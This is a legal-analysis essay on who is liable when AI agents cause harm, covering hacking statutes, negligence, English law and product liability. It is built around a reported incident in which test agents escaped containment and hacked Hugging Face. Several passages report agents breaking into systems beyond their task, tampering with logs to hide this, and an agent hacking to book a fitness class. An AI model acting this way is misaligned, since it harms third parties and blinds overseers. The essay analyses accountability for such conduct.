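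OpenAI's reported conduct doesn't fit this well. Staff may have misjudged the monitoring alert in June, but they did look into it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR, that the agents spent days hiding their behaviour, partly by trying to interfere with logs. Tampering with logs would be evidence of guilt in a human suspect, but here it makes it less likely that staff knew what the agents were doing.

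A prosecutor could try adding together what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). At OpenAI, one team saw agents reach the internet in May, while other staff handled the June alert. Both this approach and wilful blindness help to prove knowledge, but proving that a company knew of a risk does not prove that it wanted the break-in.

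Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the growing number of incidents makes it hard for companies to claim ignorance. He told Johnson that only the first company affected could say it had not known its models could do this. Many more incidents had occurred by the time of the hearing. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to the Taiwanese article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

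Kajunju is right that this history makes a developer look more reckless with each new incident, but it is weaker evidence of intent. A developer can know that a model is able to break into a company without knowing that it will do so in a particular test, and Anthropic found break-ins in only a tiny fraction of its test runs. Similarly, a car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but people don't generally call those deaths intentional. If a developer reran a test without closing a way out that its agents had already used, another break-in would be close to certain, and the argument for intent would be much stronger.

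Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, reached the opposite conclusion from Ballard Spahr's lawyers. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

The statute's wording favours Bailey. Cohen and colleagues show that a developer may have been reckless, but they do not explain how recklessness about damage can replace the intention to gain access. They claim only that the theory is plausible, and they acknowledge that no court has ruled on it. Courts normally resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a developer that never intended a break-in is a poor candidate for the first prosecution.

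### Executive Order 14409 and the lack of public charges

On 2 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order expressly includes the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

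A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can change the elements of a federal crime. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate what the order can do when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal and civil liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order targets people who access computers illegally, so it leaves open whether a developer has done so when its agents break in without being told to.

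Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement in July. On 2 October Johnson was still discussing charges against the AI companies as a hypothetical. Prosecutors seldom announce decisions not to charge someone, so their silence could mean either that they considered Schneier's question about charging OpenAI and decided against charges, or that they never opened a case.

Ballard Spahr's lawyers advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence to an accusation of recklessness. But if the record shows that staff foresaw an escape and went ahead without fixing the problem, it may be the best evidence of what they knew.

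### Civil suits under hacking law

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA sue the violator. The plaintiff needs to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities, which is easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But the plaintiff must still prove a violation, which requires intentional access.

A civil plaintiff must also show one of several listed kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. That loss can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems. Physical injury and threats to public health or safety also qualify. Hugging Face's investigation almost certainly cost more than $5,000. The customer who lost a place in the fitness class would fall far short, though the studio might reach the threshold if it hired a security firm. Victims have two years to sue from the act or from their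 discovery of the damage.

Section 1030(g) also bars suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of computer software. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might recover by arguing that the harm was foreseeable, but a claim that a developer should have foreseen the attack and built its agent differently looks very much like a claim of negligent design. The bar applies only to suits under the CFAA, not to state tort claims. Still, it complicates the idea that older law is free of favours to industry, since Congress protected software makers in a general hacking statute long before AI agents existed.

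LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm has proposed that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the act, so the proposal would change little unless it also relaxed the requirement that access be intentional.

State hacking laws may be easier to use. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

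California's law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". This wording fits a break-in by an agent better than the CFAA's does, because it covers causing access and requires knowledge rather than intent. Kajunju's argument from repeated incidents would therefore be stronger in California. But the state law gives owners and lessees of the affected computers or data the right to sue, and the group may struggle to show it can sue over an attack on Hugging Face.

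### When the user agrees and the website objects

Intent is much easier to prove when a company sends its agent to a website that has told the company to keep it out. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's law, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept sending it after Amazon objected. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

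On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court temporarily suspended the injunction later that month. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so the order did not finally decide whether Perplexity had broken the law.

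The injunction followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit considered a company that collected users' Facebook data with their consent. The court held that the company acted without authorization after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. It compared the users' consent to lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box, and said the bank could still turn the friend away if he arrived carrying a shotgun. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use was not enough by itself, so an agent's user does not violate hacking law just because a site's terms forbid bots.

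If Judge Chesney's reasoning stands, the CFAA will apply more readily to an agent that shops for a willing customer than to hundreds of agents that break into a company's servers. Perplexity knew that its agent was going to Amazon and that Amazon objected, while OpenAI's agents chose their own target. The claim that existing law already covers harm done by AI agents is therefore strongest in a case where many people would see little harm.

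A bill from Senator Mark Warner deals with part of this conflict. He introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under the draft, agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorization, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This would discourage the kind of disguise that Amazon alleges, but it would not settle whether Amazon must admit an agent that only the customer has authorized.

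### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 describes the forbidden act more broadly than the CFAA but leaves a similar gap. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that at the time. Starting an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so a user who orders a hack commits the offence when the agent starts work, even if it never gets in.

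The knowledge requirement protects a user with a harmless goal and a developer whose test is badly contained, because they commit the section 1 offence only if they know, when starting the agent, that the access they intend is unauthorised. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the tests where the model took unauthorised actions. Its staff would not have committed the offence unless they had also intended the model to access systems without permission.

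Section 3 of the act covers recklessness, but only about consequences such as impairing a computer or blocking access to data. The defendant must still know that what they did was unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015 for attacks that cause or risk serious damage, has the same structure. Britain and the United States thus both accept recklessness about damage but require a deliberate or knowing trespass, so the problem is not just a drafting mistake in the American statute.

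Section 3A punishes anyone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used to commit a hacking offence, so it could apply to a company that sells an agent to people it expects to be criminals. But when an agent breaks in unasked, there may be no hacking offence for the supplier to have assisted. The act also gives victims no right to sue like the one in section 1030(g), so they must rely on tort and other general law.

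### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that would change the mental element for AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

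According to 葉, the bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable. Operators, who would include deployers and individual users, would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. It is unclear what recklessness would mean for an agent. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply, saying users would be liable for reckless deployment. On that reading, the man who wanted a fitness class would not be liable unless he knew there was a serious risk of hacking and ignored it.

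The change for developers would be greater. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Liability would not require proof that the developer meant to enter anyone's computer. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing what its agents could do, because the test was meant to measure their hacking ability. The case would depend on whether its containment was reasonable.

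"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low threshold for a crime that could send people to prison. Murphy has said that executives could face jail, 葉 reports. Roll Call describes the developers' offence as reckless design, which would require more, because a reckless person is normally aware of the risk. A developer that had never thought about hacking could be guilty under a negligence standard but not under a recklessness standard. The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general pursue operators and developers, so victims would not depend on federal prosecutors alone.

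According to Roll Call, Hawley said the bill would make it clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. It would clarify little for those users, since ordering an agent to hack is already a crime. But it would make developers liable for attacks their agents carry out unasked if they failed to take reasonable precautions, whereas the CFAA requires intentional access and probably does not impose that liability today.

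Ohm told Liu that existing federal and state laws may apply to the OpenAI incident, and that he wanted clearer legislation partly to avoid years of confusing cases. Lawmakers often legislate for that reason, so a proposed amendment doesn't prove that current law fails. But people who say that hacking law already covers the attack on Hugging Face need to identify a human who intended the access, and the senators' bill would remove that requirement.

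## Negligence when no one intended the harm

Negligence does not depend on intent, so a developer that never meant its agents to break into anything may still be liable for a break-in. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable without having meant to hit anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent scholarship, is therefore wrong about negligence when it describes tort law as traditionally requiring a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful outcome.

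The victim has to prove five things:

- Duty: the law required the defendant to take reasonable care towards people like the victim
- Breach: the defendant did not take that care
- Factual causation: the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken it
- Legal causation, which US lawyers call proximate cause: the carelessness and the harm are closely enough connected for the defendant to answer for it
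- Damage: the victim suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates

### Duty to a stranger

Most US courts start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. A hospital that lets an AI agent control drug pumps owes this duty to its patients, and a firm whose agent steers delivery robots owes the same duty to pedestrians it has never dealt with.

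A defendant does not owe a duty of care to every stranger it injures. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a train dislodged his parcel, which turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales that struck Helen Palsgraf farther along the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing where she was. An agent with internet access can reach computers almost anywhere, so a developer might similarly argue that it could not have foreseen who would be harmed.

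That argument looks weak against Hugging Face. Hacking agents pose an obvious risk of hacking somebody, and a company that hosts AI models and datasets is a likely target for agents trying to pass an AI test. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face may have a claim in contract, which the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class does not have.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that deployers have well-established duties of care in driving and medicine but do not owe one in every setting. An employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants, for example, may owe them no duty of care, though discrimination law still applies.

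### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Courts measure breach against what a reasonable person or company would have done. The best-known attempt to make this standard precise is in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. If a precaution would only reduce the probability, its burden is compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

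Suppose a developer's test has a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $4 million. Better containment costing $2 million would cut the chance to 1%, and a further $1.5 million of monitoring would cut it to 0.5%.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Probability of loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $4 million | $4 million |
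| Containment | $2 million | 1% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Containment and monitoring | $3.5 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $4 million |

Containment prevents $3 million of expected loss for $2 million, so leaving it out is negligent. Monitoring prevents only another $0.5 million for $1.5 million, so the law does not require it. A developer that pays for containment alone has taken reasonable care and owes the victims nothing if the loss still happens, so the remaining $1 million of expected loss falls on them. Under strict liability the developer would still choose containment alone, because that option has the lowest total cost in the table, but it would also have to compensate the victims. On these figures, negligence law deters as well as strict liability but compensates victims much worse.

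Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic, and no one has reliable figures for the chance that an agent escapes from a test. A court could still compare rough magnitudes in OpenAI's case. OpenAI could have removed the link to the proxy program through which the agents got out, or stopped the tests after the alert of 27 June. Either precaution would probably have caused some delay. A court would weigh that delay against the harm OpenAI should have expected from escaped hacking agents, which could be far greater than the harm Hugging Face actually suffered.

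Courts also treat an industry's general practice as evidence of reasonable care. A negligence claim against a developer is much stronger if the developer skipped safety testing or safeguards that its competitors routinely use. But containing AI agents is a new practice, and the tests of 2026 suggest that several companies did it poorly. Hand addressed the problem of poor industry practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

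AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) questions whether courts should set the standard of care while safety practices are still changing, since judges without technical expertise could unintentionally steer AI development. Judges also lack expertise in surgery and bridge design, but in those cases they can rely on expert witnesses to describe long-established standards, which AI developers do not have.

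Performance figures don't settle the question of negligence either. Herbosch notes that no single measure captures how accurate an AI system is, and that performing worse than a competitor's system does not in itself amount to negligence. He adds that developers must warn deployers about likely errors and explain how to use the agent reliably. A warning can help a deployer avoid harm, but it doesn't directly help third-party victims, who never see it.

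A deployer may be careless by choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care for people who monitor routine work, because nobody stays alert for hours and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. This is fair to the supervisor, but the victim then needs to find someone else who was careless, perhaps the company that designed a job no human could do well.

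### Foreseeability after the break-ins

Some scholars argue that because AI systems are unpredictable, their users cannot foresee the harm and so cannot be negligent. Herbosch replies that a defendant needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. A developer can be negligent if it should have realised that its agents might break into someone's system, even if it did not predict which flaw they would exploit.

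After the Hugging Face attack, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer at the security firm ImmuniWeb, said that agents given security tests "almost certainly will, go rogue" if safeguards are insufficient, because powerful models are "unpredictable by design" (quoted in Rutherford, 2026, *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*). His firm sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. But his point about unpredictability still weakens a developer's defence, because a company that knows it cannot predict its agents has more reason to contain them.

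Herbosch's answer depended partly on the AI of early 2025. He assumed that systems were limited to specific tasks, which made their likely harms easy to list, and he accepted that more autonomous agents might one day cause kinds of harm nobody expected. Agents now do much more varied work, which makes their likely harms harder to list. But by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged break-ins during tests, so no developer can now plausibly call another break-in unforeseeable.

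Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct, so these disclosures cannot show what OpenAI should have known in early July. Better evidence is that its own staff discovered in May that agents were reaching the internet. Anthropic had less warning because it believed its test environment was closed. A victim of Anthropic's models would probably have to show that it should have checked the connection.

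### Proving that more care would have prevented the harm

Factual causation is easier to prove when a developer was careless in containing an agent than when it was careless in training one. If OpenAI had stopped its tests in June, its agents could not have attacked Hugging Face in July. But if a badly trained agent deletes a stranger's files, the victim may be unable to show that better training would have prevented it, because even well-trained agents sometimes make such mistakes.

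In the Hand example, containment would have cut the probability of loss from 4% to 1%, preventing three out of four losses. A victim can therefore argue that the lack of containment more likely than not caused the loss. A civil court requires no more than that to prove causation, so the victim can recover the full $100 million.

Now suppose the only available precaution was better training, which cost $1 million and cut the probability from 4% to 2.5%. It would have reduced the expected loss by $1.5 million, so omitting it was negligent. But it would have prevented only 37.5% of losses. With only these statistics as evidence, a court would find that the loss would probably have happened anyway, and the victim would get nothing. A developer that understood this could skip the training without ever paying damages.

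Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice law. When a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, some US courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance. In the training example, the developer would pay $37.5 million whenever the loss occurred. The loss has a 4% probability, so the expected payment is $1.5 million. That is more than the training costs, so the developer again has a reason to pay for the training. But courts apply the doctrine mainly in medical cases, and Herbosch concedes that other victims "will struggle to receive compensation".

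Good records can make statistics less important, because an agent's logs may show exactly what went wrong. The defendant usually holds the logs. Herbosch argues that reasonable care should include keeping logs, and that a company without logs will find it hard to prove it was diligent. The European Union considered a stronger measure, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, but later abandoned it.

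### When a user steps in between

A developer may argue that someone else's decision caused the harm. Judges are receptive to this argument if a user deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. An essay in Noema describes a developer that does all the standard safety training and testing before releasing a model, which a criminal then manipulates into running a huge internet scam. The essay argues that the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

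But a later person's wrongdoing does not always relieve the first wrongdoer of liability. US courts may hold a defendant liable for making another person's misconduct possible, particularly if the risk of that misconduct was the reason the defendant had to take care. Herbosch therefore expects the defence to play only a small part in AI cases. He may be too confident about deliberate crime, because his example is a Tesla accident in which the company blamed the driver, and a driver's inattention is much easier to anticipate than a particular fraud.

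The man who wanted a fitness class only asked for a place, a harmless request that would not obviously break the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. His agent chose to hack, but an agent is not a person whose free decision could relieve a human of responsibility. A court would more naturally treat the hacking as the result of a risk the developer had created, provided that the risk was foreseeable.

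### Losses of money alone

Many people harmed by AI agents lose only money, and negligence law may be weakest in these cases. Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" if it doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. US law imposes no general duty to avoid causing such a loss.

The rule against recovering purely economic loss can defeat a negligence claim even if everything else is clear. After a huge gas leak in Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when residents moved away. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic loss, because such losses spread so widely that courts would have no sensible way to limit liability.

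Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and secure its systems, but nobody has reported physical damage to its servers. The company could argue that the tampering itself damaged its property. If a court disagreed, the cost of the investigation might be pure economic loss. A business that merely relied on Hugging Face and lost sales during an outage would have an even weaker claim. Trespass to goods, the tort that most resembles a break-in, generally requires proof of intent, which a negligence claim was supposed to avoid.

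Negligence law works best for physical injuries, such as when an agent crashes a car or gives a patient the wrong dose. When the harm comes from an agent's hacking, trading or booking, the person suing may prove carelessness and still recover nothing.

### How far the doctrine would have to change

Herbosch calls for targeted refinements to tort law and rejects "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is unusual enough to need a new legal framework. But his refinements are larger than "targeted" suggests, and include extending loss-of-chance damages beyond medicine and imposing strict liability for some training failures. He also concludes that, on economic grounds, developers should in principle be strictly liable for most of the harm their agents do, and that present law falls short of this. In a shorter version of the argument, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle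 Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he accepts that unless victims get help with proof, they bear the loss and companies have less reason to be careful. His work therefore supports the claim that existing law covers agents, but gives little support to the claim that it is sufficient as it stands.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, rely less on courts. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), they argue that technology already restrains agents. An agent acts on the outside world through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program make requests of another, and the program that receives a request can refuse it. In one of their examples, a historian's agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million. Her credit card company declines the payment, and no harm is done.

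This is convincing for shopping, where a bank and a seller both have to cooperate, but much less convincing for hacking, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without its cooperation.

Desai and Riedl also rely on alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. They suggest that courts could use this training as a benchmark for liability, now that it is standard in the industry, and that legislatures might offer a safe harbour to companies that pass rigorous tests. The Hugging Face attack shows the danger of a benchmark based on training alone. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. If a court treated alignment training as sufficient care, a developer could meet the standard while leaving an obvious gap in its containment.

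Law professor Andrew Selbst took the more pessimistic view in "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020). He focused on people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors and drivers. They may be unable to tell when an opaque system is wrong, and they cannot stay attentive indefinitely. Holding them to an ordinary standard of care may therefore make them liable for human limits they cannot overcome, while lowering the standard leaves victims uncompensated. Selbst concluded that if society finds AI too useful to give up, it will probably need a way to compensate victims regardless of fault.

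Herbosch agrees with much of this description but argues that courts can examine the decision to rely on the system. This can help a victim establish negligence if the system was a poor choice. But if a hospital reasonably adopts a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, a patient harmed by one of the tool's mistakes may have no claim.

The essay in *Noema* similarly argues that developers are liable only if they neglect well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. This is slightly too narrow, since *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to require a precaution that is not yet established. But the victim has to persuade the court to do so, usually with less technical knowledge than the developer. A central part of Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability is that negligence law leaves harm uncompensated when developers took reasonable care, and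 that this harm could be enormous for very powerful systems. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, adds that contracts limiting liability further shield the companies that create AI products from responsibility for the harm those products cause.

### English law

In England, the most detailed recent account is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version on 7 July 2026, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

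The taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm without a new regime for AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". But when a criminal misuses the system, the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable for a stabbing. Exceptions include systems that are obviously dangerous and lack suitable safeguards, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

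The taskforce also thinks that companies building general-purpose models will usually not be liable when others use those models in unforeseeable ways or without enough testing. The maker of the model behind the fitness-class agent could rely on this if another company had built the agent and tested it poorly, but OpenAI could not in a case like Hugging Face's, because it ran the agents itself.

Causation may be easier to prove under English law than under American law. When several careless parties each contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution is necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to show only that the defendant made a material contribution. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this should not apply to AI. Employers and hospitals also owe certain people, but not strangers, duties that they cannot delegate. The final statement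 says they are likely to be liable if an AI system harms someone owed such a duty, even if using the system was not negligent.

Strangers who suffer pure economic loss do little better than in the United States. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the draft statement, explains that liability generally requires a special relationship in which the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant. A hacked company will rarely have such a relationship with the developer of the agent that hacked it.

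The Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, warned in its discussion paper "AI and the law" (2025) that there may be some harm for which no person is liable. The paper mentioned giving AI systems legal personality as a radical option, but made no recommendations. Freshfields reported in July 2026 that the commission was reviewing product liability, including how it applies to AI and other software.

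The two bodies disagree less than it may seem. The taskforce described how judges would probably apply existing principles, and accepted that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which usually means on the victim. It had few decided cases to work from, so it was confident about how judges would rule but had not established that victims are compensated in practice.

### California's AB 316

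California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, addresses one small part of the problem. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, presents it as a "simple but powerful guardrail".

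It is simple, but there is little sign that it changed who wins. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

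Victims also still have to prove everything they had to prove before the statute. Business groups had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature amended it in September 2025, and the final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it could still use the more serious form of that defence, that no reasonable company would have foreseen what they did.

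AB 316 therefore mostly restates the law. Its main practical effect may be to stop a future court from accepting that an agent's own decision frees the humans behind it from liability, and to save victims the expense of arguing the point. It is also an AI-specific statute that exempts nobody. The amendment only let the industry keep defences it already had, including the right to argue that someone else was at fault.

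## Whether an AI agent is a product that can be defective

Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it and that the defect caused the injury. The injured person need not have bought the product. Florida's highest court, for example, extended this protection to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976). People harmed by AI agents could benefit from both rules, but only if a court accepts that an agent is a product and that it was defective.

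### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

US law recognises three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: one item differs from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it
- Design defect: the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, so every copy has the same fault
- Warning defect: the maker failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk

Manufacturing defects are rare in software because copies are normally identical. A developer might install a corrupted file by mistake, but an agent that deletes the wrong records usually runs on the same model as every other customer's agent. Most victims will therefore have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

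Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was available and what it would have cost. California courts accept either test. Under the state's risk-utility test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

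Many other states make plaintiffs prove more. They follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This is close to proving that the manufacturer was careless. If no reasonable alternative existed, the victim normally loses, so many accidents go uncompensated even though liability for design is called "strict".

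The consumer-expectations test suits some agent cases well. A user who asks an agent to book a fitness class doesn't expect it to break into a computer system to get a place. But users may have no clear idea how many mistakes to expect from an agent that manages their email, which gives a jury little to measure the agent's performance against.

### An agent with too many permissions

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an agent that reorders drugs and updates patients' charts. By default, the agent can also change the speed of the drug pumps, which neither job requires. The agent misreads a chart, doubles a dose and injures a patient.

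The patient has a strong case. The alternative design the patient's lawyer proposes is the same agent without access to the pumps. The risk was foreseeable, because agents make mistakes and a wrong dose can kill. The developer could have withheld that access without any new technology, and the agent could not then have caused the overdose. The hospital would have lost almost nothing, since it had not bought the agent to run pumps.

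The case is harder if adjusting the pumps is the agent's job. A nurse could approve every change, but that would delay urgent treatment, and a nurse who receives hundreds of requests may stop reading them. A better alternative might let the agent make small changes alone and require approval for large ones. The result would then depend on expert evidence about how many injuries the limit would prevent and how many patients the delays would harm.

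An agent's permissions are easier to challenge in court than its training, because an engineer can identify the exact permission the developer should have withheld and rerun the task without it. Containment is likewise easier to challenge than training in a negligence case.

If the hospital switched on access to the pumps, the developer will blame the hospital. The developer may still be liable if it should have expected hospitals to do this and could have made the setting safer.

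Product liability is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face because it applies to products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. OpenAI had distributed neither the research model behind most of the activity nor the version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Negligence law does not require a sale, so it is better suited to a claim by Hugging Face.

### Why courts hesitated to call software a product

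Judges developed strict product liability for mass-produced goods. *The platform is the product*, an article on SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, traces the doctrine to Justice Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that manufacturers can guard and insure against dangers that the public cannot. The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes things such as electricity if their distribution and use are similar to those of tangible property.

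Software often looked more like a service than a product. Programmers wrote or adapted it for one business under a contract, and its failures usually cost the business money rather than causing physical damage. Contract law normally governs such losses. Product liability in most states covers physical injury and damage to other property but not purely financial loss, so calling an agent a product would not necessarily help the customer who lost a place in the fitness class.

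Courts also refuse to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product. But it suggested in passing that software might be one when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

California courts have recently disagreed about whether product liability law applies to apps. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a court rejected product liability claims about social media because the platforms were intangible and people used them in different ways. The judge thought negligence law was better suited to the technology, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. In *Neville v. Snap*, another court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. *K.G.M.*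 shows that plaintiffs can still win after a court rejects their product liability claims, though they then have to prove carelessness.

SCOCAblog argues that courts should look at what a company does. On this view, an AI medical app is a product because it replaces human judgment with an engineered system that the company distributes on a large scale. The argument is persuasive for an agent that a developer sells in the same form to thousands of businesses, but weaker for one that a consultant builds and adjusts for a single client. That kind of agent resembles the custom software that courts have treated as a service.

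In one respect, product liability is easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot's maker can argue that any harm came from words, which the law does not treat as products, but that argument is much harder to make when an agent has changed a patient's dose.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on AI as a product concerns a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn.

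The company argued that its app was a service. Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, and held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' humanlike mannerisms.

This distinction is hard to maintain for a chatbot, because its mannerisms consist largely of words. A character's insistence that it is human could be both evidence of a design choice and an expression of an idea. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output as speech. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, and left the question open.

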